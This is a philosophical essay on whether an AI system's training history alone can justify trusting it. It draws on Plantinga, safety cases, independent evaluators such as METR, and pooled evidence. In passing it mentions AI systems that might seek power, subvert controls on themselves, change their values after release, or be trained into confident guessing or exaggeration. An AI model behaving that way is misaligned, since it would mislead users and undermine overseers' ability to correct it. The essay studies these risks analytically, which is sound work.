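The situation is different when an AI system does the assessing. Suppose a firm has too many answers to read and uses a second system, produced by the same kind of training, to check the first. If each is wrong about 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the second will also be wrong on roughly a tenth of the questions the first gets wrong. But if training gave both systems the same misconceptions, the second may approve all of the first system's errors. A system that reasoned about its own training would be even closer to Plantinga's naturalist. Dale and Saad consider a similar case involving values. They expect an AI system that behaved well throughout training to change its values if, after its release, it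 encounters a good argument for distrusting them for the first time.

The weaker conclusion is also easier to accept, because someone who stops believing that one chatbot is reliable gives up very little. Dale and Saad note that arguments against a large part of what we believe are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs.

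### Does training ignore the truth?

Some philosophers think that T counts more strongly against R. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* describes their view that language models produce "bullshit", meaning speech made without regard for whether it is true. A language model contains a statistical representation of the order of words in its training text, and these philosophers think its output sounds very much like that of someone who doesn't care about the truth.

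But a process that does not aim at truth can still produce mostly true results. People rely on barometers, for example, because air pressure moves the needle. R depends on whether the things that affect a system's outputs correlate with the truth. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "next-token prediction" is a very general description of many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the last word of a syllogism about Socrates is a logic problem. Training on such examples does not rule out a model learning to reason from them.

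Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that a record of past success is consistent with both shallow pattern matching and a general capacity, so we cannot tell from it alone whether a model will still succeed when someone changes the problem. One of their examples is an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". Language models correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, but they gave the same answer to altered versions in which the mother had died or the riddle stressed that the surgeon was a man. Their correct answer to the original riddle was therefore not good evidence that they had followed the story. Grzankowski and colleagues add that people make similar mistakes, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it.

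Their subject is whether models have minds, so applying the point to R is a further step. If it carries over, the first premise is easier to defend with "inscrutable" than with "low". To get a low figure from T alone, someone would need to show that this kind of training rules out reliability or makes it unlikely. Emily Bender and colleagues made a claim of that form about understanding in 2021, arguing that a model cannot write with any idea of what its reader is thinking because nothing in its training involved communicating with another person. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could learn to represent what people think and want by predicting what they write, or through training on their preferences. Still, a training history can be consistent with two hypotheses and make one of them much more probable. For example, a model trained on millions of varied arithmetic problems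 should be more likely to have learned to add than one trained on a hundred copies of the same sum.

Training does seem to explain away one kind of output, a system's reports about itself. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a model trained on people's descriptions of conscious experience could produce such descriptions without having any experiences. By the same reasoning, a system's statement that it is reliable is poor evidence for R. The training text includes many people vouching for themselves, so the system might well make the statement whether or not R is true.

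### When predicting text requires tracking the world

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out mathematically which differences in the world a model must keep apart in order to predict text as well as possible. Suppose that the world can be in any of several states, each of which makes some texts more likely than others. A model "merges" two states if it treats them as the same. For any given way of merging states, the lowest average prediction error is:

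H(Y | C, W) + M

Y is the next token, C is the text so far and W is the state of the world. H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains when both C and W are known. M is the penalty for merging states, measured as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the correct next-token predictions for those states. This divergence measures how much the predictions differ and is 0 when they are identical. M is therefore 0 exactly when the model merges only states that lead to the same next-token probabilities throughout the training text, ignoring contexts with zero probability.

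Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and its state determines the next word, "open" or "closed", in 4% of the training contexts. In those contexts, a model that merges the two states can do no better than give each word a probability of one half. This adds one bit of error each time, or 0.04 bits on average across all contexts. Dalla Riva also considers a preference for simple representations, expressed as a penalty of β for each bit of complexity. Keeping the two states apart takes one bit, so it lowers the total of error and penalty only if β is less than 0.04. If the bridge mattered in only one context in 100,000, a very slight preference for simplicity would be enough to merge them. He presents the penalty as an explicit model of such a preference, not as a description of actual training.

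He tested the theory on small transformers, which have the same basic design as large language models. In one experiment, he trained them to predict code in Lisp, a programming language in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. He varied the share of the training code that kept its brackets, without labelling any of it as balanced or unbalanced. He then measured how much better the models predicted new, correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The score was −0.002 when none of the training code kept its brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. So the models became sensitive to the bracket rule without being taught it directly, but only when its effects were present in the training code.

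In another experiment, models trained on English, French and German made larger errors on Italian and Finnish, and still larger ones on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an unknown script. They also disagreed with one another more. Dalla Riva proves that two predictors can be equally good on all the training text and still disagree about a context that never occurs in it, so the training score does not determine which one a developer gets. This supports the first premise if R covers conditions that the training did not. A system's aims may be especially hard to infer from T, because what it would do with unusual power or privacy may not have affected its score.

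The results count against a blanket claim that training ignores the world, but they concern the best possible predictor and very small models, and Dalla Riva says they are not about honesty or calibration. Plantinga's Paul, who thinks every plant and animal is a witch, would count as tracking the world in Dalla Riva's sense because he distinguishes the edible witches from the poisonous ones, even though nearly everything he says about them is false. Likewise, a model that predicts text well must sometimes predict a popular myth, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. It may represent the difference between the myth and the facts, since people write differently about each, and still repeat the myth to a user.

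### Blind selection and guided training

Plantinga's low estimate was for unguided evolution. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, notes that Plantinga suggests guided evolution is the better theory. People guide the training of AI systems, so on this point training is more like the guided evolution he favours than the unguided evolution he attacks.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine how much this guidance matters. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. AI systems meet these conditions, because developers keep and copy some models and abandon others. Boudry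 and Friederich answer that a process can meet all three and still be very unlike evolution in the wild. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do. They also borrow ideas from competing products and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural evolution mostly works by small modifications passed from parent to offspring.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select for docility and obedience. Competition between AI companies therefore need not produce selfish systems, just as competition between breeders need not produce aggressive animals. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Their argument removes one reason for thinking that P(R | T and K) is low, but it doesn't show that the probability is high, since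 an obedient system may still say many false things.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a similar reply to the fear that AI systems will seek power as humans do. It raises the possibility that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways isn't very hard if people are actively trying to, which evolution was not. It also points out that power is useful for many objectives, so a system with the wrong objectives could have a reason to seek power even though it didn't evolve.

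How much guidance helps depends on what the people giving it can observe. A breeder who wants a gentle dog can see whether it bites, but a rater who wants true answers may not know which ones are true. Suppose a rater gives an answer 1 point if it seems right, −1 if she notices that it is wrong, and 0 if the system says it doesn't know. The system has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. If the rater notices 90% of wrong answers, a guess scores 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.9), or −0.26 points on average, so training will favour admitting ignorance. If she notices only 10%, a guess scores 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.86 points on average, so training will favour confident guessing. Raters who notice most errors in arithmetic but few in medieval law could therefore make a system more reliable in arithmetic and less reliable in medieval law, even though they want true answers in both.

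Where the right answers are available, developers can train a system directly for accuracy, which natural selection never does. Dalla Riva ran a version of the bracket experiment in which a label after each piece of code showed whether its brackets were balanced. The models' prediction error on that label was 25.6 when none of their training code was labelled and 0.19 when all of it was. This kind of training can greatly raise the probability of R, but only in subjects where somebody has the answers.

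Guidance also makes reliability more likely only if the guide wants reliability. Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues raise this objection to Plantinga's own alternative in *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*. They see no reason to suppose that God would aim to give people true beliefs, and they cite Bible passages in which God deceives people. The makers of a sales chatbot may likewise want it to exaggerate. The fact that people guided the training therefore adds little to K unless K also includes what those people wanted and what they could check.

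Dale and Saad distinguish the correct goal, the goal that developers intend, and the goal they actually specify, for example in a scoring rule. Guidance can fail where these goals differ. If R means that a system behaves as its developers intend, a gap between the intended and specified goals threatens R, but a gap between the correct and intended goals doesn't, because a system can do exactly what its developers want even when what they want is bad. If R means that the system has good aims, both gaps matter. Dale and Saad argue that, if certain debunking arguments are right, natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth. Developers who fully succeeded in passing on their values would then pass on the errors in them too.

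### All the systems that the training could produce

Plantinga asks about creatures a lot like us on another planet. For AI, the corresponding population is all the systems that T could produce. These systems may differ because training runs can start from different random numbers or use the data in a different order. Plantinga chose his population to set aside our instinctive trust in our own minds. Considering every system T could produce lets us set aside the impression a particular system has made on its users and ask what we should expect if we knew only how developers had made it.

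Plantinga's planet is hypothetical, but part of the population for T already exists, because developers often train many systems by similar methods. The first premise excludes only the record of the system under discussion, so K can include the records of the others. If K includes the fact that forty-eight of fifty earlier systems from nearly the same training were reliable, the probability of R for the next one may be high, which would make the premise false. The argument is strongest for a new kind of training that has no such predecessors. In intermediate cases, an assessor has to decide whether a system trained on ten times as much data, or with a different kind of feedback, belongs in the same group as the earlier ones.

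The answer also depends on how much detail T contains. All the models in Dalla Riva's bracket experiment fit the description "small transformers trained to predict Lisp code", but some could not tell correct brackets from shuffled ones and others did so easily. Someone who had only that description would have no basis for predicting which kind she would get. Knowing that the training code kept its brackets would help her a great deal. But an assessor of a large commercial model may not know which detail matters as the brackets did here, and the developer may not have published it.

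Adding detail to T does not always help. If T includes all the data, code and random numbers, it may fit only one system, and the assessor then has the same problem as the radiographer whose class contained only one scan.

A detailed description of how a system was made can also include the system's record, which K is supposed to omit. Suppose a developer continues training until the system correctly answers 95% of a set of problems kept out of its training data. This is a fact about how the developer made the system, so it seems to belong in T, but it is also a test result. If T includes it, P(R | T and K) may be high, but the probability will still depend on the system's record. If T leaves it out, the population will include systems that the developer would have kept training. Plantinga's stated exclusions don't determine whether T should include the score, because they rule out propositions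 that are equivalent to R or entail it, and a score of 95% on a sample of problems is not equivalent to R and doesn't entail it.

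## The view that a competent assessor's knowledge should count

An experienced evaluator would use her judgement to decide whether a test score belongs in the training history, and one proposal is to let such a person's knowledge fix the probability that a system is reliable. On this competent-assessor view, the probability of R is how confident in R an assessor with stated evidence and skills would be if she made no mistakes. It need not match anyone's actual confidence. If a chief executive is 99% sure that a system is reliable, but such an assessor would be only 70% sure after reading the same records, the probability is 0.7. This definition and the three versions of it below are a reconstruction.

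### Three kinds of assessor

The assessor could be an ideal reasoner, who sees every logical consequence of her evidence. A trained AI system consists of a very large set of numbers and fixed rules for calculating with them. An ideal reasoner who had the numbers could work out how the system would respond to any question, and if she also knew the right answers, she would give R a probability of 0 or 1. The developer's engineers have the same numbers, but they can try the system on only a small share of the questions that people might ask, so they cannot find out which probability she would give. Two ideal reasoners could also start from different initial weights, as in Carnap's urn example, and reach different probabilities without either making a mistake.

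A less demanding version of this view takes the assessor to be a person whose mind works properly, as Plantinga does for epistemic probability. She can't do billions of multiplications in her head, so she can reasonably be unsure what a system will do even if she can see all its parameters. But most people whose minds work properly don't know how to test a language model.

The assessor could instead be an actual expert, such as an independent evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists what such a person needs, beginning with expertise, which includes knowing how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two conditions as enough access to learn how the company trained its models and how its safeguards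 work, and freedom to publish. Expertise and access correspond to the skills and the evidence in the definition, and independence removes one common source of error. Freedom to publish doesn't change the probability, but without it the public may never learn what the assessor concluded.

People can ask an actual evaluator for her opinion, but she will sometimes be wrong. If the probability that a system is reliable were whatever she said, she could never be wrong about it. It seems better to treat her verdict as evidence of what she would conclude if she corrected all her mistakes.

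### The case for the view

The view sets a standard that actual opinions can fail to meet. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about the use of its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk. Anthropic may have been sincere in its confidence, but an assessor who made no mistakes would have been less confident on the basis of the same survey.

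The view also prevents a developer from benefiting from its own ignorance. A company that never tests its diagnostic system on images from old scanners has no failures on such images in its K. If the stated evidence includes the tests that a competent assessor would run, the company gains nothing by skipping them.

Engineers in other industries already work in a similar way. Published standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, and a manufacturer has to meet them however confident it is. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI systems. Developers and researchers have instead borrowed another engineering practice, the safety case.

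### How an assessor examines a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one whose top claim is that "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument is that the system lacks the ability to do serious harm. The top claim divides into the claims that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks more effective in any realistic setting and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. These divide further until they reach claims that data can support directly.

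In one part of their hypothetical example, the developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. It supports this with claims about three activities. The conclusion follows only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. An assessor who suspects a delay between activities has found a defeater, because the developer could still take nine days even if all three claims were true.

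Barrett and colleagues add a third type of defeater to Pollock's two. This undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself, for instance by showing that the incident logs are inaccurate. In Pollock's terms, the possible delay is an undercutting defeater, and a record of a real incident that took nine days would be a rebutting one.

They use Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby developed. The assessor first checks that every deductive step is valid and that every other step makes its conclusion probable enough to pass a threshold chosen in advance. She then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Finally, she decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to allow the system's release. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the search include outsiders whose explicit aim is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their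 own systems.

An assessor can also try to calculate her confidence in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny and who has been right on nineteen of every twenty such occasions. She can be 95% confident in her forecast. For a safety case, they tried two ways of combining confidence in the separate components. If there are n components, all of them must be true, and the assessor has confidence c in each, then her confidence in the whole is:

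- cⁿ by the product method, which assumes that the components are independent
- 1 − n(1 − c) by the sum-of-doubts method, which adds up the chances that each component is wrong

The fragment they studied had seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component by either method. If she were 95% confident in each, the product method would give 0.70 and the sum of doubts 0.65. A full safety case has many more components, and with a hundred she would need to be about 99.95% confident in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that confident in claims about the future. They add that a different structure could help. For example, if two independent arguments support the same claim and each has a 10% chance of failing, there is only a 1% chance that both will fail.

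To assign a confidence to each component, Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for obtaining estimates from a panel of experts, with language models as the experts. Other people could then repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But if the question is whether a language model is reliable, the panel may make the same mistakes as the model being assessed, and repeating the procedure would not correct them.

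Many specialists distrust these calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the final number means little on its own and should serve only to compare arguments or show where more work is needed. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some quantitative methods give implausible results and that proponents seldom test their methods by experiment. They also describe a study in which researchers interviewed nineteen practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive one. Engineering practice therefore supports having skilled people judge the evidence, but it gives much less support to the idea that their judgement yields a particular value for P(R).

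### What outside evaluators can see

An outsider usually has much less evidence than the developer. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to send the model test questions and tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the results.

That same month, Anthropic pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. In the terms used here, it wants the outsider's K to be closer to its own.

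Anthropic announced the consultancy Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. On 15 October it said it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six members, with company computers, office space and internal tools. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

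OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), they can examine only the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, and speak only to employees it has selected. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

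The blogger thezvi welcomes these projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the arrangement a retreat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

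Needing access can also make an evaluator less independent. The companies decide whom to admit, so an evaluator who wants to return may hesitate to offend them. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, however, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

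### Assessors without a track record

A weather forecaster can show that she is competent because she makes a forecast every day and soon learns whether it was right. Someone who assesses new kinds of AI system reaches few verdicts and may wait years to learn whether they were correct. Suppose an assessor has declared twenty systems reliable, each with 95% confidence, and was right about all of them. If her verdicts were right only 90% of the time, she would still have a 12% chance of that record. It would take twenty-nine correct verdicts in a row to reduce that chance below 5%, and by then developers might be using a different kind of training. She also has to keep her measurement tools up to date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

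In a 2026 report on expert and superforecaster views of the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only indirect evidence about competent assessors, because the median panel member may be worse than the best assessor, and forecasting how capable systems will become is different from judging whether one system is reliable. The finding is more relevant to arguments that depend on what a system cannot do, like the one that Barrett and colleagues studied. Experts who underestimate AI systems will find such arguments too convincing. If R is the claim that a system answers medical questions correctly, the same tendency would make their probability for R too low, so an assessor can't correct for it by lowering every estimate.

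Even specialists with inside access can be surprised. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. He concludes that their earlier estimates were mistaken. That may be too harsh, since competent assessors should revise their estimates when they see new evidence, but their surprise does suggest that the estimates they made without it deserved less trust.

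A defender of the view could answer that assessors could build a track record within months, without waiting for real failures. Somebody else could train systems with known faults, hide them among sound systems, and count how many of the faults an assessor finds. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that ordinary training produces, so an assessor could do well on the trials and still miss the failures that matter most.

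### Disagreement and the return of the original question

Competent assessors also disagree. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold, which it reaches when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its report and much other unpublished data, so the two disagreed despite sharing much of the same evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed with one another on some points. This dispute was about the speed of research, not about R, but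 there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about reliability.

The view can accommodate disagreement. One side may have made a mistake, or the evidence may allow a range of reasonable probabilities, which Plantinga's definition permits. But a range can be too wide to be useful. METR's estimate of the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times, which leaves open whether Anthropic had reached a threshold of two. The two sides could also pool their evidence, but then the relevant knowledge would no longer be that of one assessor.

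A more serious objection comes from METR's review of the February risk report. METR wrote that if it had to rely solely on the evidence in that report, it would probably disagree with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research. Without that later evidence, the same reviewers, with the same skills, would probably have reached a different verdict. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on unpublished material, only some of which the company had shared with METR.

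What a competent assessor would say depends on what she knows. A member of the developer's staff, a visitor with four months of restricted access and a researcher who can only use the public product may all be competent. The view as defined doesn't specify whose knowledge to use, so it leaves open which background knowledge should fix the probability.

A defender of this view can reply that competence includes knowing what evidence to ask for. A good doctor who has seen only a blurred scan orders another one rather than just reporting a probability of cancer. METR similarly recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and Apollo plans to say which questions it could not assess. K could then be the evidence a competent assessor would insist on before giving a verdict.

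This narrows the choice, but how much evidence she should insist on depends on what is at stake. After a week of tests, she might release a system that schedules hospital appointments, but she might demand years of records for one that chooses drug doses. She may also not know what to ask for when the kind of training is new. In Dalla Riva's experiment, someone who hadn't thought to ask whether the training code kept its brackets would have missed the fact that mattered most. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have. The competent-assessor view therefore gives better guidance about how to reason from a body of knowledge than about which body to use.

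### When other people should adopt the assessor's number

Most people who use AI systems can't assess them and have to decide whether to trust someone who can. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers when people should defer to an AI system that outperforms human experts. His account can be adapted to human experts who assess AI systems.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view of deference, on which a layperson treats an authority's verdict as a weighty reason and combines it with her other reasons. The alternative, preemptionism, holds that the verdict should replace her own reasons, because if a doctor is right more often than you are, mixing your opinion with hers will tend to make you less accurate. But no authority knows everything, and a patient who sets aside all her own reasons may discard something the doctor never heard about. On Lange's view, a layperson should by default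 defer strongly to an authority with a well-established advantage. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the authority's validated domain, if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has relevant evidence that the authority plausibly didn't consider.

METR's work shows how some of these conditions would apply. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR says it did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so nobody should use the summary as a verdict on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On the early-warning threshold, two qualified authorities disagree, so a reader shouldn't simply adopt the answer of whichever one she read first.

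The condition about new evidence is harder to apply, because someone can't combine their evidence with the assessor's unless they know roughly what the assessor's evidence was. Suppose an assessor gives a diagnostic system a 0.95 probability of being reliable, which is odds of 19 to 1. A clinic manager has seen it make a series of errors that would be ten times as likely if it were unreliable. If the assessor didn't know about these errors, the manager should divide the odds by ten, which gives 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 0.66. If the assessor had already taken them into account, dividing again would count them twice, so the manager should stay at 0.95.

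Confidentiality can make this impossible. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR admits, as Rodriguez tells her audience in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A reader with relevant evidence of her own can ask METR whether it already had that evidence, but METR may not be free to answer.

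## The view that humanity's evidence at a given time should count

On the collective-evidence view, the evidence that humanity has at a given time fixes the probability of R, so one person's figure can be wrong because of something somebody else knows. For example, METR has seen evidence about Anthropic's models that it may not publish, and a customer may have seen failures that METR never heard about. This statement of the view and the three versions below are a reconstruction that draws on philosophers who hold that a community can know things, but who write about science rather than AI.

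### The same system on two dates

Let K(t) be humanity's evidence at time t, and let R be the claim that a system with training history T is reliable. On this view, the probability of R at time t is P(R | T and K(t)). Suppose this is 0.5 on 1 March. On 2 March a laboratory gives the system a test that reliable systems pass 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. The probability rises to 0.8 if the system passes and falls to 0.2 if it fails, although nobody has altered the system.

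Anyone who said 0.5 on 1 March was right given the evidence at that date. An inquiry into whether a company should have released the system that day would need that figure. The company would need the new figure to decide on 3 March whether to withdraw the system.

Before the test, 0.5 is also the average of the two values that the probability may take afterwards. The system has an even chance of passing, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Everyone can therefore be sure the test will change the probability, but not whether it will raise or lower it. If a developer expects further tests to lower its probability for R on average, its present probability is already too high.

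Evidence can also disappear. If the system fails and the laboratory's staff then delete the records and forget the result, the probability goes back from 0.2 to 0.5, though nobody has learned anything in the system's favour. People who know about the deletion could count it against R, but if nobody remembers the deletion either, anyone who holds the view has to accept the higher figure.

### Pooled, shared and published evidence

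"Humanity's evidence" could mean the pooled evidence, which is everything that at least one person knows. It includes a failure that one engineer saw yesterday and has not mentioned to anyone.

Humanity's evidence could instead mean the evidence that everyone shares. Taken literally, this includes almost nothing about any AI system, because many people have never heard of the system. The idea is more useful for a small group, such as a developer and a regulator, but the shared evidence shrinks with each person who joins. Even two people may both know something without it being common ground. If a whistle-blower has told the developer and the regulator about the same failure, and each thinks the other hasn't heard, neither will bring it up.

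Humanity's evidence could also mean what a diligent person could assemble from published sources. This evidence leaves out secrets, but it may include things that nobody now knows, such as the findings of an article that its few readers have forgotten. It also includes facts that nobody has connected. One paper might list the data that a developer used for training, and another might show that the same data contained the questions from a medical examination. Perhaps nobody has read both, but anyone who did would have a reason to distrust the system's examination score.

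### Two results and four probabilities

Suppose everyone starts with even odds on R. A laboratory then obtains a result that is four times as likely if the system is unreliable as if it is reliable. An outside tester obtains one that is three times as likely if the system is reliable as if it is unreliable. Once we know whether the system is reliable, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. Neither the laboratory nor the tester has told anyone its result. To update on a result, we multiply the odds on R by the result's likelihood if the system is reliable divided by its likelihood if the system is unreliable.

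| Evidence | Odds for and against R | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| The laboratory's | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| The tester's | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 3 to 4 | 0.43 |

The pooled figure differs from the average of the two opinions, which is 0.475. The difference is larger when the results agree. If both results favoured reliability 3 to 1, the laboratory and the tester would each give a probability of 0.75, but the pooled odds would be 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. Surveying people's opinions can therefore fail to show what their combined evidence supports.

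Sometimes people can pool their evidence without revealing it. Suppose the tester's contract allows her to state her probability but not her result. The laboratory can work out from her 0.75 that her result multiplies the odds by 3, and move from 0.20 to 0.43, but only if it knows that she started with even odds. If she had started at 1 to 3, the same 0.75 would mean that her result multiplies the odds by 9, and the laboratory should move to 0.69.

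The published evidence depends on who publishes. If only the tester does, the public has a result that favors reliability by 3:1, which alone would give a probability of 0.75. But the laboratory's silence may also be evidence. Suppose its test was the one described above, which reliable systems pass 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. If people know that the laboratory ran the test and would have announced a pass, they can infer that the system failed, and the probability falls to 0.43. If they think there was only an even chance that the laboratory ran the test, the silence has a probability of 0.6 if the system is reliable and 0.9 if it isn't. The odds then fall from 3:1 to 2:1, which gives a probability of 0.67.

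### Evidence as knowledge

These calculations assume that the results are genuine. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Alexander Bird, in *Knowing Science* (2022), also concludes that evidence is knowledge. He takes evidence to be whatever we can infer knowledge from, not only what someone has observed.

Nobody can know something false, so on this account a false report contributes less to K than it appears to. Suppose a technician types 95% where the true score was 59%. Readers of her report may all believe that the system scored 95%, but their evidence is only that the report gives 95%. They can't detect the error by reading the report, so they may be wrong about what their evidence is. To estimate the collective probability, someone would have to find out what other people believe and which of those beliefs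 are knowledge.

According to Bird, the scientific community as a whole knows what science has discovered. In *Ross on Bird*, a review of Bird's book, Ross connects this account of evidence with the way scientists now work. They rely on instruments and automated analysis, and divide the work among specialist authors, so the basis for a conclusion seldom includes a report of what anyone saw or heard. Tests of AI systems are often like this. One person writes the questions, a program puts them to the system thousands of times, a second program marks the answers and a statistician summarises the marks. Nobody may have read most of the answers, yet it is natural to say that the team knows the system's score.

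The idea that inquiry belongs to a community is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1868 that individuals cannot hope to attain the ultimate philosophy and "can only seek it for the community of philosophers".

If knowledge belongs to a community in this way, it probably doesn't include a result that one company keeps secret, since other researchers can't check the result or build on it. Bird's account therefore seems to fit the published evidence better than the pooled evidence. But a company's security team may know that its model has failed, and it would be strange for a view about humanity's evidence to ignore what the team knows because its members are not scientists or have not written a paper.

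### Why someone might hold the view

The view is impartial between people. The laboratory's 0.20 and the tester's 0.75 each depend on what one of them knows, whereas the pooled 0.43 is based on everything both know. The shared 0.50 is also impartial, but only because it leaves out both results.

This impartiality matters most in public decisions. When a regulator decides whether hospitals may use a diagnostic system, the decision affects the developer, doctors and patients, who all know different things. The regulator would struggle to defend a decision based only on what the developer knows, or on what an average patient has read. A regulator who wants the probability based on humanity's pooled evidence also has a reason to demand the laboratory's result before deciding.

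A developer can raise the published probability by hiding a failure, at least if outsiders don't suspect anything, but this doesn't raise the pooled probability, because the developer's own staff still know about the failure. The two versions of the view would therefore give developers very different incentives if their right to release a system depended on the probability.

The view also explains how research can change what everyone should think about a system without changing the system. Similarly, a mathematical conjecture can become more probable as people check more cases, even though it was true or false all along.

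Humanity's evidence doesn't determine a probability by itself, because people can give the possibilities different initial weights, as with Carnap's urn. The view specifies which evidence to use, but it therefore still needs something like a competent assessor to reason from that evidence, and competent assessors disagree.

### Evidence that nobody has put together

In the example, nobody assigns R a probability of 0.43 or has the evidence to do so. For a real system, the pooled evidence would include unpublished test results from several companies, the private observations of millions of users and technical knowledge from many fields. No one could take all of it in. One might reply that some estimates of the world's population are better than others, even though nobody knows the exact figure. But people who estimate a population can usually send out more census-takers, while a hospital cannot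 make a laboratory share its records.

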